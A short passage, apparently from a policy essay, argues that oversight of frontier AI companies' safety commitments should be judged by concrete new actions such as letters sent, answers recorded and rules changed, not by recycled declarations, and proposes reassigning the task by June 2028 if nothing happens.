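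The hardest failure to notice is a product that survives in name only. The OECD could publish a page about the Seoul commitments every year while the same eight companies still had no framework for severe risks. G20 leaders could "welcome" the work on frontier AI in a sentence copied from the previous declaration. Attendance and publication dates would look fine in both cases. A better test is whether anyone has done something new, such as writing to a company, recording its answer, or changing a rule after an incident.

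A year is long enough to hire two analysts and send eight letters. If that has not happened by June 2028, the Geneva agreement should return the task to a named government, which could give it to another body before the companies' promises are forgotten. Some results will take longer to judge, since the OECD needed more than a year to turn the Hiroshima code into published company reports.
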